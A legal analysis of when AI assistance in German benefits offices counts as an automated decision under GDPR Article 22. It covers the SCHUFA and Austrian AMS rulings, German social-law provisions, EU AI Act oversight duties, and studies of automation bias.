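The AMS won its first appeal in December 2020, before Austria's Federal Administrative Court. Unlike the German court of the same name, this court hears challenges to authorities' decisions at first instance. It held that Article 22 covered only decisions made without any human involvement, and that the guidelines clearly left the decision to the advisers. Advisers who ignored the guidelines and copied the score would be misusing the system, which the court treated as a separate matter.

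The Verwaltungsgerichtshof overturned this ruling on 21 December 2023. It agreed with the AMS that the statute was clear enough to permit processing the data in general, including health data. But it held that the score could be an automated decision even though advisers made the final decision, because the bank in SCHUFA had also made the final decision. Training and instructions might show that advisers did not rely exclusively on the score, but the score could still have been decisive.

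The lower court had not established which other factors advisers considered or how much weight they gave them, so the Verwaltungsgerichtshof sent the case back without ruling on whether the score was decisive. It added that the employment service statute contained no provision that would justify the system under Article 22 if the score turned out to be a decision.

The court also held that counselling jobseekers does not prepare a decision on unemployment benefit, and belongs to the part of the AMS's work in which it acts like a private service provider. Article 22 could still apply, because being put in the wrong group might affect a person significantly. A recommendation on the start-up allowance is an easier case in this respect, since it leads directly to an administrative act.

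#### The 2025 ruling

On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court again decided for the AMS. It found that the advisers' involvement was "not merely formal, but rather substantive in nature". Advisers always spoke to jobseekers before assessing them. They could, and sometimes had to, depart from the calculated value, and the system could not overwrite their corrections. They could also see an explanation of each classification and ask a specially trained colleague to check the classification. Managers could monitor how often advisers changed the result and step in if someone routinely accepted it.

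The data protection authority had cited expert reports that people tend to adopt algorithmic recommendations. The court saw no signs that advisers would treat the score as decisive despite the guidelines and controls. This was a prediction based mostly on the written instructions and safeguards, because advisers had used the system only in a voluntary pilot and compulsory use never began. The ruling usefully describes what serious human involvement could look like, but it is weak evidence that busy advisers would have behaved that way for years.

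VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports that Austria's Public Employment Service (AMS) had to delete the system's data after the ban and that the project has ended for good. The ruling may not settle the legal question, however. According to Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025), the court did not allow an ordinary appeal, but the data protection authority could still try an extraordinary one.

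The Verwaltungsgerichtshof has since confirmed the test from 2023 in cases about credit scores. In the most recent case, decided on 11 June (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2026), a man wanted information about a score that a mail-order company had looked up. The lower court had found it enough that companies generally treated such scores as decisive. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof instead required a finding that somebody had made a concrete decision about this man and that the score had decisively influenced it.

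A benefit claimant with a refusal letter can easily point to a concrete decision, but it is harder to show that the program decisively influenced it. Evidence that officials in her jobcentre usually follow the program would help, but on this approach a court would still want to know what happened in her case. German courts are bound by the CJEU's rulings but not by the Austrian ones.

### Advice or routine adoption

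The best argument for keeping advisory software outside Article 22 is that the article covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Lawmakers could have regulated every decision that software influences, but they chose a narrower rule. If strong influence were enough, an authority could break the law by improving its software, because officials tend to follow a program more often the more reliable it is.

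This argument is convincing where an official has really examined the claim. It does not apply to the official who approved the refusal of the start-up allowance after eight seconds. He did not speak to the woman, and there is no sign that he read her business plan. He had the same power as the Austrian adviser to depart from the recommendation, but he did none of the work that would have given him a reason to use it. If he approves all his refusals this way, the recommendation determines the outcome just as a low score did for a loan application.

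The difficult cases lie between these two. Suppose a program recommends refusing 100 applications. One official studies each file for half an hour and refuses 97, while another clicks through all 100 in 15 minutes and also refuses 97. Both draw strongly on the recommendation if judged by results, as in SCHUFA, but the first official makes his own decisions if judged by powers and procedure, as in the Austrian ruling of 2025.

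The second approach fits the purpose of Article 22 better, because the first official would have noticed a reason to decide differently if there had been one. But an authority should not be able to rely on a procedure that exists only in a manual. The GDPR requires the authority to be able to prove that it processes data lawfully, so it needs some record of what officials examined. How often officials override the program is part of that evidence, but agreement with the program does not by itself show whether they were careful.

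The dispute is awkward partly because Article 22 was written for fully automated decisions, which benefits offices seldom make. *When is a decision automated* argues that the legal definitions do not cover systems that assist people instead of replacing them, and proposes a more detailed classification of systems to identify which fundamental rights are at stake. This would help lawmakers more than judges, who would still have to decide whether the prohibition applies.

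A program that sorts letters or finds a missing payslip does not determine anyone's claim, so "show-stopper", the heading NEGZ used for Article 22 in its slides on AI in administration after the two cases, is too pessimistic as a general description. It is fair for a program that recommends refusals to officials who have no time to check them.

### Does section 31a SGB X provide an exception?

If a recommendation counts as a decision, the jobcentre needs a law that permits it. Section 31a SGB X is the obvious candidate because it expressly allows fully automated administrative acts. National lawmakers also have more freedom to regulate data processing for public tasks than for private credit scoring.

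But Article 22 also requires the law to contain safeguards, and the CJEU set out in SCHUFA what these must include. The person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, state her view and contest the decision. The authority must use suitable mathematical or statistical methods, minimise errors and correct them, and prevent discrimination.

German social law covers some of this well. People can object to a decision and go to court, and authorities must consider relevant statements that a program would miss. The general part of the Social Code also prohibits disadvantaging people because of race, ethnic origin or disability.

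A person normally decides on an objection, but section 31a does not give the claimant a right to a human decision, whereas the Hessian bill would. Section 31a also does not address the quality of statistical methods or checking for errors.

Section 31a, read together with the rules on objections, is probably sufficient for a fixed-rule program that calculates the monthly payment, as long as a person decides the objections. Such a program has no statistical method to test, and the authority can correct a wrong amount by recalculating it. The safeguards are too weak for a model that predicts a claimant's behaviour. A court might fill the gaps with the general duties in the GDPR, but under Article 22 the law that permits the decision should itself provide the protection.

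On the more convincing reading, section 31a does not permit discretionary decisions to be fully automated. The jobcentre might argue that the official's click made the refusal of the start-up allowance a human decision. If a court finds that the program's recommendation was decisive, the jobcentre cannot then defend the refusal as an automated decision permitted by section 31a. It would have breached Article 22 and failed to exercise its discretion.

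Article 22 itself does not distinguish between bound and discretionary decisions. The German parliament could therefore permit automated recommendations on start-up allowances, or even automated refusals, if it laid down adequate safeguards and stayed within the Basic Law. It has not done so in section 50b SGB II.

### The proposed amendment

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the "Digital Omnibus", which would amend several EU laws, according to the Austrian data protection authority (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025). Article 22 currently begins with a person's right not to be subject to an automated decision. The amended article would instead allow such decisions only in listed cases, which would still be contract, law and explicit consent. A company could rely on the contract exception even where a human could have made the decision.

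EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights organisations, criticised this as a move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The criticism makes more sense for companies, because the contract exception would become easier for them to use. The change makes little difference to authorities, which would need a law permitting the decision under either wording. The new wording could still influence judges in doubtful cases, since the CJEU used the provision's protective purpose to support its broad reading.

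The member states, which negotiate in the Council, were less keen on the change. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), published in March, EDRi welcomed a compromise text that appeared to drop the changes to the structure of Article 22. The latest documented text, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), is a revised compromise of 21 May. It is a negotiating document, and an amendment becomes law only if the Council and the European Parliament agree on it. The state of the talks in December 2026 is uncertain, and the present Article 22 applies until an agreed amendment takes effect.

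Even the Commission's version would change little for a jobcentre. It would still need a national law with safeguards for any decision based solely on automated processing, and the proposal does not define how strongly an official may draw on a recommendation before it counts as the decision.

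## Kinds of AI assistance in a benefits office

How much an official relies on a program depends partly on what it provides. A search tool that finds a job offer in the file leaves almost every decision to the official, while a program that approves the application unless the official objects leaves very little to decide. Summaries, calculations, flags, scores, recommendations and drafted letters fall between the two.

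The man who needs a driving licence for his early shift could encounter any of these kinds of AI assistance when he asks his jobcentre for the 3,200 euros.

### Search, summaries and calculations

With document retrieval, the official types "driving licence" and the program lists the job offer, the driving school's estimate and a note of a phone call with the firm. This is clearly assistance, because he reads the documents himself and makes every choice. But if the search misses a badly scanned page, he decides on incomplete facts. A search of the jobcentre's guidelines might also find the paragraph with a 2,500-euro ceiling but miss the next one, which allows exceptions. The official may then think he has no choice above that sum and fail to exercise his discretion.

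The Federal Employment Agency's family benefits office has used image recognition to read the enrolment certificates that students submit in child benefit cases. Enrolment is a simple question of fact, and an official who doubts the result only has to look at the certificate.

A summary is riskier because the official sees what the program selected from the file, although he still chooses the outcome. Suppose the man's file has 90 pages and the summary includes the sentence "Left a warehouse course after three weeks." The sentence is true, but the summary omits a letter on page 61 in which the course provider explains that his daughter was in hospital at the time and that he had asked to come back. The official takes the sentence as a sign that the man may not finish his driving lessons either. He weighs it against the job offer for 20 minutes and refuses the application.

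This official exercised his discretion but misused it by failing to consider a relevant fact. More time would not have helped, because the letter was not in the material he was weighing. The summary is still best called assistance, since he formed his own view, but it affected the outcome more than a recommendation he might have rejected. The amount of work a program takes over is therefore only a rough guide to its influence.

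A program can link each sentence of a summary to the page it comes from. This lets the official check what the summary contains, but not what it leaves out. To find omissions, the official could read the whole file, which would make the summary pointless, or ask the claimant about any fact that counts against him. The jobcentre could also send the claimant the summary and ask what is missing. Section 25 SGB X does not require the jobcentre to disclose preparatory work during the procedure, but does not seem to forbid disclosure either.

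The Landschaftsverband Rheinland, an association of cities and districts, plans to use AI to help assess the needs of people with disabilities. According to its *Digitalisierungshilfen für Leistungsempfänger*innen* (2025), an AI assistant with dictation and read-aloud functions would help people describe their needs and wishes in their own words. Other AI tools would help staff assess needs and plan support. The new procedure would record the person's own view separately from the service provider's. This is a useful precaution because a summary that blended the two could hide a disagreement that an official needs to resolve.

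The association describes the AI as mere support for routine tasks. In May 2025 it was still preparing the tender for the software, so the considerable time savings it announced were expectations. It also wants AI to eventually post invoices with no employee involved, which is less sensitive because an invoice for an agreed service does not determine anyone's entitlement.

A calculation tool could add up the cost of the theory course, driving lessons and tests, and compare the total with the price of a moped. The official can check the sum and is still free to choose, so this too is assistance. The tool becomes a problem when developers build a policy into it, for example a payment field that rejects any amount above 2,500 euros. The official then cannot enter 3,200 euros, even if he thinks the man needs the full amount. Whoever programmed that field has made a discretionary choice for every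 applicant, and an official who accepts the limit fails to exercise discretion over the remaining 700 euros.

### Flags for checking

A flag marks a possible problem for the official to see, such as a different address for the man on the driving school's estimate. The official decides whether to look into it and what to do as a result. This is assistance, but the official misuses his discretion if he treats the flag itself as a reason to refuse.

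The pension insurance has a new statutory task of this kind in auditing employers. Its auditors check at least every four years whether each employer has reported its staff and paid contributions correctly. Under the SGB VI amendment act, published in the Bundesgesetzblatt (2025), the federal pension insurer must prepare these audits with an AI system that calculates probabilities that point to possible breaches, such as incorrect contributions. The rule is in section 28p SGB IV (common provisions on social insurance) and has applied since 24 December 2025.

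Auditors already received hints from simple rule-based programs. The new system uses machine learning to look for patterns in payroll, accounting and insurance data. The Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Arbeit und Soziales* (2025) explains that the results are only hints and the auditor decides on the legal assessment and how to proceed. The insurer was piloting the system at the time. The committee expected more efficient audits but gave no measured results.

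The committee also considered the intrusion proportionate because every employer faces regular audits anyway. A flag mainly affects where the auditor looks. This argument is weaker for benefit claimants, because a flag may be the only reason anyone investigates them. Stampfl observes that authorities used to justify new software mainly by efficiency and savings, but that for AI they also cite better service, personalisation and the detection of overpayments and fraud.

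### Payment patterns under section 64a SGB II

The Bundestag's labour committee added section 64a to the 2026 reform of SGB II. Under the version in its *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Arbeit und Soziales* (2026), the Federal Employment Agency supports jobcentres against organised benefit abuse through preventive, analytical and coordinating measures. The committee was mainly concerned with cases where several people work together to obtain benefits unlawfully, often across districts, so that no single jobcentre sees the whole pattern.

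The committee mentions payment analysis only in its reasons, as one example of how the Agency could look for such patterns. There it refers to suitable IT systems but does not specify AI. Section 64a probably allows the Agency to analyse payment data it already holds, but it is hardly a sufficient basis for searching every claimant's bank account.

The committee planned one central and five regional centres, at a cost of about 10.5 million euros a year from 2027. It estimated savings of about 32 million euros a year based on two pilot projects, but did not state how many suspicions in the pilots had proved unfounded. The AfD parliamentary group welcomed the focus on benefit abuse but asked how the checks would work in practice.

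Suppose the Agency finds that jobcentres in three districts have paid for 43 claimants' lessons at the same driving school within two months. The school may be charging for lessons that nobody takes, or it may be the only one within 40 kilometres. The Agency informs the jobcentres, and the man's jobcentre sets his application aside until someone has checked the school. In December he loses the job. The jobcentre has not refused his application, so he has no administrative act to contest. He can normally sue for failure to decide only after six months, although he could ask the social court for an urgent order.

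The committee described the Agency's analysis as structural and independent of individual cases, and emphasised that the Agency would neither examine nor decide them. This is accurate as long as the Agency is only looking for patterns. But section 64a also requires it to inform the responsible authority if it finds signs that benefits were unlawful, and the authority can hardly follow this up without finding out whose benefits they were.

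The responsible authority then decides what to do. If a jobcentre investigates everyone connected with a flagged pattern and hardly anyone else, the flag in practice determines whom it investigates, and the jobcentre no longer makes the choice SGB X gives it about how far to investigate. The recognised errors of discretion fit this only loosely, because they mostly concern the outcome. They apply directly if the official later refuses the driving lessons because of an unresolved suspicion.

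The flag therefore assists the decision on the man's application, but it comes close to being the decision to investigate him. An official should be able to dismiss it with a short note, for instance that the district has only one driving school. Investigating a few randomly chosen unflagged cases would also help, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the flags find more abuse than random selection would.

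A flag is also not enough to stop a current benefit. A jobcentre can provisionally stop payments without a formal decision if it learns of facts that end the entitlement, but a flagged payment pattern is only a reason to look for such facts.

### Scores, recommendations and drafts

A score reduces the man's prospects to a number, such as a 38 per cent chance of still being in work after a year. The official sees the number, perhaps with the factors behind it, and still chooses the outcome. If the model has already lowered the score because the man left the warehouse course, and the official then holds the course against him again, the official gives it too much weight and may misuse the discretion. The score may also measure the wrong thing, since the jobcentre needs to know how this licence would affect the man's chances in this job.

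A score is assistance if the official treats it as one piece of evidence. It comes close to a decision when it puts people in a category that excludes them from certain kinds of help, as the lowest group did in the Austrian jobseeker classification. If a jobcentre funds driving licences only for people with a score above 50 per cent, the official can still discuss an applicant's situation but has no real choice about whether to fund the licence.

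A program that recommends an outcome goes further, because to advise "refuse" it has to weigh the man's chances against the 3,200 euros, using either a threshold that someone chose or patterns in past decisions. The official can still decide differently, but he now has to find a reason to disagree. If the jobcentre requires a written explanation only when he departs from the recommendation, agreeing is also less work. An official who believes he must follow the recommendation fails to exercise his discretion. A program that lists full payment, payment in stages, a moped and refusal, with arguments for each, would leave him more freedom than one that recommends a single option.

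An AI recommendation still counts as assistance if the official checks the relevant facts before agreeing to it, for example by reading the job offer and looking up the bus timetable. An official who clicks to agree after eight seconds has not had time for such checks, so the recommendation no longer counts as assistance.

When the AI drafts the decision, the official receives the outcome together with the reasons for it. He can change any sentence, but may have no reasons of his own to compare with the draft. The likely error is again a failure to exercise discretion, and a well-written letter makes that failure harder to notice.

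The order of work probably matters more here than the software. If the official first writes down his decision and the reason for it ("pay in full, no other way to reach the 5:30 shift") and then asks a language model for a letter, the model helps with the wording. The model influences the decision much more if it proposes the outcome and the official reads the letter afterwards, although the finished letters may be identical.

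### Approvals without a click

The last design is a pre-filled approval that takes effect after, say, 48 hours unless the official objects. If he is ill or has 70 other cases waiting, the payment may go out without his review. The claimant gets his money quickly, but if nobody opens the file, nobody has chosen to pay him, and the jobcentre has failed to exercise its discretion even though the result favours him.

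This is best described as an automated decision that an official can veto. On the more convincing reading of section 31a SGB X, discretion is a reason for an official to handle the case, and an opportunity to object does not count as handling it. If the pre-filled decision were a refusal, the man would also lose his job because of the same legal error.

A more attractive design approves clear cases automatically and sends only possible refusals to officials, who decide them with the program's help. The approvals are fully automated decisions, which current law probably does not allow for discretionary benefits. Parliament could sensibly permit this design for a 19-euro train ticket.

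Automatic approval can do more harm when payments are larger, because they use up a shared budget. Suppose a jobcentre has 200,000 euros a year for the costs of starting work, and by September its program has spent 170,000 on requests below 2,500 euros. When a man applies for a larger amount in October, an official considers his case carefully but has only 30,000 euros left for the rest of the year. The program never assessed his application, but it restricted the official's choice by approving many others that nobody compared with his.

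"Approval" also has to mean granting everything the person asked for. A program that pays the man 2,500 of the 3,200 euros and closes the file has refused him 700 euros without an official's decision. An official who sees only possible refusals may also come to expect a problem in every file. To counter this, the jobcentre could mix into his queue some unlabelled applications that the program would have approved, which would also show whether he refuses any of them.

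### Training AI on claimants' data

A jobcentre needs thousands of old files to develop a score like the one in the man's case. The Bundestag's *Modernisierung der Sozialverwaltung debattiert* (2025) reports that the government thought existing law did not provide enough certainty for developing AI and proposed a legal basis in the SGB VI amendment act. The Bundesagentur für Arbeit's *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf SGB VI-Anpassungsgesetz (AnpG)* (2025) welcomed the plan to let authorities train AI models with social data.

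The Bundestag passed the *Gesetz zur Anpassung des Sechsten Buches Sozialgesetzbuch und anderer Gesetze* on 6 November 2025. On 19 December, the Bundesrat, the chamber of state governments, did not send it to mediation (Bundesrat, 2025). The act's provision on AI development, in section 67c SGB X, took effect on 24 December. It applies across social administration, although the act is named after the Social Code's book on pensions.

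The law published in the Bundesgesetzblatt allows authorities to train, validate and test AI with social data they collected for another purpose. They may do this only if they need the data and anonymised data would be unsuitable because they would distort the results. The AI must also serve one of the authority's own tasks under the Social Code. Authorities may obtain data from each other if the data are connected with the recipient's field of work.

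Authorities must pseudonymise the data by replacing names and similar details, so that identifying someone requires additional information. The government's draft was less strict, but the Bundestag committee excluded the use of "real" social data. Authorities must also set a deletion period and take precautions, such as letting only a limited number of qualified employees see the data.

A pseudonymised file can still reveal who a person is. A neighbour could easily identify a 34-year-old with two children and a job offer from a logistics firm 28 kilometres away, even if the file replaced his name with a number.

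The new rule covers developing an AI system. The Bundestag committee explained that whether an authority may process social data when it later uses the system is a separate question. The Agency could therefore train a model on old applications for driving lessons, but it could not rely on section 67c to score this man or to let the score decide his application. According to the committee, development also includes further training of a purchased model if this changes the model's parameters, so an authority could adapt a commercial language model to its own letters.

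In its reasons, the committee also wanted authorities to test for possible bias, though the provision does not mention this. Testing may not reveal a further weakness of past files, which can show whether people who received a licence kept their jobs, but not what would have happened to those the jobcentre refused if they had received one. If officials mostly funded younger applicants, the model learns little about how a licence would have helped older ones.

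### Where assistance ends

No German statute sets a general test for when assistance becomes a decision. One could ask who signed the decision, whether the program influenced the outcome, whether the official could really have decided differently, or whether he considered the reasons himself. The answers often diverge:

| Case | Signature | Causal influence | Real possibility of another outcome | Independent consideration |
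|---|---|---|---|---|
| The official finds the bus timetable with a search tool and grants the licence | Official | Probably yes | Yes | Yes |
| The official refuses after reading a summary that omits the daughter's illness | Official | Probably yes | Limited, because he lacks the decisive fact | Yes, on incomplete facts |
| The official approves a recommended refusal in eight seconds | Official | Probably yes | Only if he has time to examine the file | No |
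| The official studies the file and agrees with the recommendation | Official | Uncertain | Yes | Yes |
| A pre-filled approval takes effect unopened | Nobody | Yes | Only if he opens it in time | No |

A signature is easy to check and shows who is formally responsible, but it doesn't show whether the official studied the case before signing.

The causal influence test is closest to the SCHUFA judgment and reveals more, but nobody can observe what the official would have done without the program. An authority could let some officials work without it and compare the results, but that would show only the average effect, not whether the program changed the outcome for this man. The test is also too broad. A search tool that finds the bus timetable may turn a refusal into a grant, but hardly anyone would say the tool made the decision. Strong influence is a good reason to examine a procedure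 more closely, but it is not enough to show that the program made the decision.

An official has a real possibility of deciding differently from the program only if he has the power to do so, enough information and time, and no reason to fear trouble for disagreeing. An authority can check much of this before it introduces a program. An official who has to handle 80 recommendations in an eight-hour day has six minutes for each, which may be enough for train tickets but not for driving licences. Checking these conditions is useful for designing a workplace, but an official who has every opportunity to disagree may still never do so.

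Independent consideration fits discretionary decisions best, because section 39 SGB I gives the claimant a right to a proper exercise of discretion. An official must actually weigh the claimant's circumstances, not just have the opportunity to do so. The official may adopt a program's reasons after checking them against the file, and need not spend half an hour on every small request.

If an official merely clicks on a program's draft, perhaps nobody has considered the case. When a head of department signs 50 letters a day that her staff have written, a member of staff has considered each case, even though nobody claims that she has done so herself. This difference answers the objection that authorities have never been so strict with human drafts.

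Proving that the official considered the case is harder, because he does this in his head. One modest solution would be for him to note the decisive fact and his provisional choice before he sees the recommendation. For the man with the early shift, the note could read "First bus 6:40, no lift available, pay in full." A language model could also write that line, so it is evidence only if the jobcentre can show that the official wrote it himself.

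## What human oversight requires and whether it works

Such a note would be a simple form of human oversight, in which a person can and must understand, question, override or stop an AI system's output. No German benefit statute requires one. The EU's AI Act will oblige authorities to organise oversight for many of the systems described so far, but it largely leaves open what the official must do before he clicks. Whether that is enough depends on how people respond to recommendations from a program.

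### Which benefit systems are high-risk

The Act applies only to AI systems, meaning machine-based systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. Not every automated decision-making program meets this definition, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). A program that calculates the monthly payment by fixed rules infers nothing, so it is probably outside the Act even if it makes the decision without a human.

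The strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, and Annex III lists most of the relevant uses. Point 5(a), in the wording on artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers AI systems intended for public authorities to evaluate people's eligibility for essential public assistance benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The monthly payment clearly qualifies. The driving licence is arguably "essential" too, because the Commission's examples include unemployment support and this man needs the licence to take the job, though a jobcentre might dispute this.

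The classification depends on the purpose that the provider intends. The provider is whoever develops a system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, and the authority that uses it is the deployer. If the Federal Employment Agency builds a tool for its own staff, it is both. The European Commission's *Essential Services* sorts typical tools as follows:

| What the tool does | Classification | The Commission's reason |
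|---|---|---|
| Recommends whether to grant unemployment benefit | High-risk | It evaluates eligibility and recommends the outcome |
| Generates the eligibility decision itself | High-risk | It evaluates eligibility and decides on it |
| Flags applications for investigation | High-risk | A flag can lead to delay, suspension or refusal |
| Answers legal questions about a particular application | High-risk | The answers materially influence the official |
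| Answers factual questions, such as the applicant's age | Exempt | It supplies existing facts without evaluating them |
| Summarises medical reports | Exempt | The official must still review the relevant information |
| Translates applications | Exempt | The translation does not decide eligibility |
| Passes applications to the responsible official | Outside point 5(a) | It does not evaluate eligibility |

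The tool that searches the jobcentre's guidelines for a ceiling is therefore probably exempt if it only finds the relevant paragraph. If it also indicates that the ceiling applies to this applicant, it is high-risk, because it answers a legal question about his case.

These classifications are not binding, and only the CJEU can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission planned to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026, according to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Issue 6 draft high risk guidelines* (2026).

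### The exemption for narrow tasks, and profiling

Article 6(3) exempts a system on the Annex III list if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, including because it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. The text reproduced by activemind.legal lists four situations in which this exemption applies. The system may perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of work a person has already completed, or prepare an assessment. It may also detect patterns in earlier decisions, or deviations from them, as long as it does not replace or influence the completed human assessment without proper human review.

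The exemption for summaries is the least convincing. The Commission exempts them because the official must review the relevant information in the original reports before deciding. But busy officials use summaries to avoid reading the originals, which is how the letter on page 61 about the daughter's illness went unread. When an official skips the review on which the exemption depends, the summary can materially influence the decision.

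A provider might also try to split a large system into small tools that each perform only a narrow task, such as extracting facts, sorting them or drafting a paragraph. According to Cuatrecasas' *Draft guidelines on high-risk AI systems* (2026), the Commission reads the exemption narrowly and denies it to parts of a larger system that together influence a decision. That seems right, because the official sees only the combined result.

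None of the four situations exempts a system that profiles people. Profiling has the same meaning as in the GDPR, so a program that gives the man a 38 per cent chance of still being in work after a year profiles him. It is high-risk even if its maker calls the score preparatory and the official is free to ignore it. A summary tool can also lose its exemption if someone adds a line such as "likely to abandon training".

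The rule is strict but sensible. The exemption is based on the assumption that a preparatory step has little effect on the outcome, but a judgement about what sort of person the applicant is can affect everything that follows. For example, an official who has read that an applicant is unreliable may judge her business plan differently.

The provider makes the first assessment itself. If it claims the exemption, it must document its reasons and register the system in an EU database. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, kept the registration requirement but shortened the entry, which must still name the ground for the exemption but no longer has to summarise why the provider thinks it applies. National authorities can request the full assessment, but a claimants' organisation will learn little from the database about why a jobcentre's summary tool was exempt from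 the high-risk duties.

### What Articles 14, 26 and 27 require

The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people overseeing it must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, and notice when it malfunctions. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output in any particular situation, and to stop the system.

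Article 14 mentions automation bias by name and requires the provider to enable overseers to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, especially where it recommends decisions to people. Under a lenient reading, an on-screen warning might be enough, although someone can know about a bias and still have it. The article does not require the provider to show that overseers find errors.

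Article 14 sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which recognises people from a distance by features such as their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for law enforcement and border control. The legislature did not extend this requirement to refusals of subsistence benefits.

Article 26 contains the authority's duties as deployer. As reproduced in activemind.legal's *Article 26*, it requires the authority to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This is probably the most useful sentence in the Act for an official with 70 cases waiting, because "support" can reasonably include time. But the article leaves the authority free to organise its own resources and sets no maximum caseload or minimum time per case.

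The duty to train overseers has become more important since the amendment weakened the more general duty in Article 4. That article used to require providers and deployers to ensure, as far as they could, that staff had sufficient knowledge of AI. It now requires only measures that help staff develop this knowledge, and it expressly does not oblige anyone to guarantee a particular level. Article 26 still requires that the people who oversee high-risk systems have the necessary competence.

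Deployers must also keep the automatically generated logs under their control for at least six months. A log might show that an official approved a recommendation eight seconds after opening it. If the woman with the repair shop files an objection and then goes to court, six months may have passed before a judge asks for the log. A jobcentre that wants to be able to prove careful review should keep its logs longer.

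According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, public authorities must also comply with registration duties. Employers must inform workers' representatives and the staff who will be subject to a high-risk system before using it at the workplace.

The commentary in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024* notes that a public authority must assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it. Under Article 27, the authority must describe how and how often it will use the system, whom the system affects, what harm it could do, how people will oversee it and what happens if something goes wrong. It must also report the results to the market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act. Since the amendment, it can include or refer to relevant parts of its data protection impact assessment. This saves work, but a data protection officer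 may not have considered whether six minutes are enough to judge a start-up allowance.

An authority can take on the provider's duties without developing a system itself. If a jobcentre buys a general language model for drafting letters and then instructs its staff to use it to recommend which applications to refuse, this new purpose makes the system high-risk, and the jobcentre is considered its provider under Article 25.

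### When the duties begin

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The amendment moved the date for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national supervisory bodies were not ready. Until then, a jobcentre can use a high-risk system without carrying out the assessment in Article 27 of the AI Act, but it must still comply with German social law and the GDPR, including the limits in Article 22 of the GDPR.

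If an authority puts a system into service before 2 December 2027, the Act applies to it only once its design changes significantly. But systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

According to Recital 39 of the amending regulation, this depends on when the first unit of a type and model entered service. If one jobcentre started using a recommendation program in November 2027, a hundred others could probably introduce the same unchanged program in 2029 and still wait until August 2030 to apply the safeguards. This protects investments in software, but claimants in those districts would get them almost three years later.

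### Oversight is not the same as deciding

The Act does not require a person to make any benefit decision. The Commission lists systems that decide eligibility themselves as high-risk, which means the Act allows them under conditions. An overseer could monitor 2,000 automated decisions a day on a dashboard, look into anything odd and have the power to stop the program. That might satisfy Article 14 even if she never considered any applicant's circumstances.

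Galetta and Hofmann (2024), in *Künstliche Intelligenz kommt, das öffentliche Recht bleibt*, observe that EU public law has no equivalent of section 35a VwVfG, which excludes decisions involving discretion or a margin of assessment from full automation. The AI Act, adopted after they wrote, does not contain one either. They also consider it an illusion that an authority can remove discretion and produce automated decisions with indisputable results. Programmers usually build the interpretation of the law and the discretion into the software that prepares the decision. The field that rejects any amount above 2,500 euros for driving lessons is a small example.

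A jobcentre therefore cannot defend an automated refusal of the start-up allowance by pointing out that it complies with the AI Act. The European Commission says in its draft that a use listed among the examples may still be unlawful under other legislation. On the more convincing reading of German law, an official must still exercise discretion in the woman's case.

Conversely, an authority can breach Article 26 of the AI Act even if its official studies every file and fully exercises his discretion, for instance because nobody has trained him to recognise the model's typical errors. The Act requires the authority to put him in a position to control the system, which is separate from his own duty under German law to weigh the case.

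### How often people overrule a program

Psychologists first studied automation bias in aviation. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, had students perform a simulated flight task with reliable instruments. Some also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to alert them, these students missed events that students without it noticed. They also tended to follow its wrong advice even though the instruments contradicted it.

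This was long the standard expectation for public offices too. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) tested it in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, with three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants making decisions about teachers' employment saw a prediction of a teacher's performance, attributed to either an algorithm or a human expert, and other information that conflicted with it.

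In the first experiment, with 605 participants, people were no more inclined to follow the algorithm than the expert. The second, with 904 participants, and the third, with 1,345 civil servants, confirmed this. This is good evidence against a special deference to machines, but it does not show that people check advice well, because participants could have relied too heavily on both the algorithm and the expert.

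Officials in real offices, unlike participants in experiments, also have supervisors, targets and a queue. In 2014, Poland introduced a program that sorted unemployed people into three profiles after a computer-based interview with 24 questions. The profile determined what help they could get, and people in the third profile could get very little. Staff could change the assigned profile. *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz, 2015) reported that staff did so in 0.58 per cent of cases.

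If the Polish program put only 5 per cent of people in the wrong group, staff corrected at most about one error in nine. The low override rate could instead mean that the program made very few errors, but an error rate far below 5 per cent would be surprising with 24 questions and three groups. Explanations at the time for the low override rate included lack of time, fear of trouble with supervisors and a belief that the computer was objective. Clerks could also influence a profile earlier through how they recorded answers, which the override rate would not capture.

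In 2018, the Polish Constitutional Tribunal objected that a regulation, not a statute, determined which data the program used. The government abolished the profiling in 2019. The override rate therefore describes a discontinued system, but it remains one of the few figures from a whole country's daily practice.

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul et al., 2025) reports a large experiment by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service. Its result was more worrying than those of the Dutch experiments. About 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system. Some used a system that discriminated, and others used one that its developers had programmed to be fair.

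The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the other one, and their oversight did not prevent discrimination when they used the discriminatory one. In later interviews, participants said that they put their company's interests before fairness, and many lacked guidance on when to override a recommendation. Hiring and lending differ from social administration, where an official has a legal duty to treat people equally that a bank clerk may feel less strongly. But the participants did this kind of work for a living, so inexperience does not explain the result.

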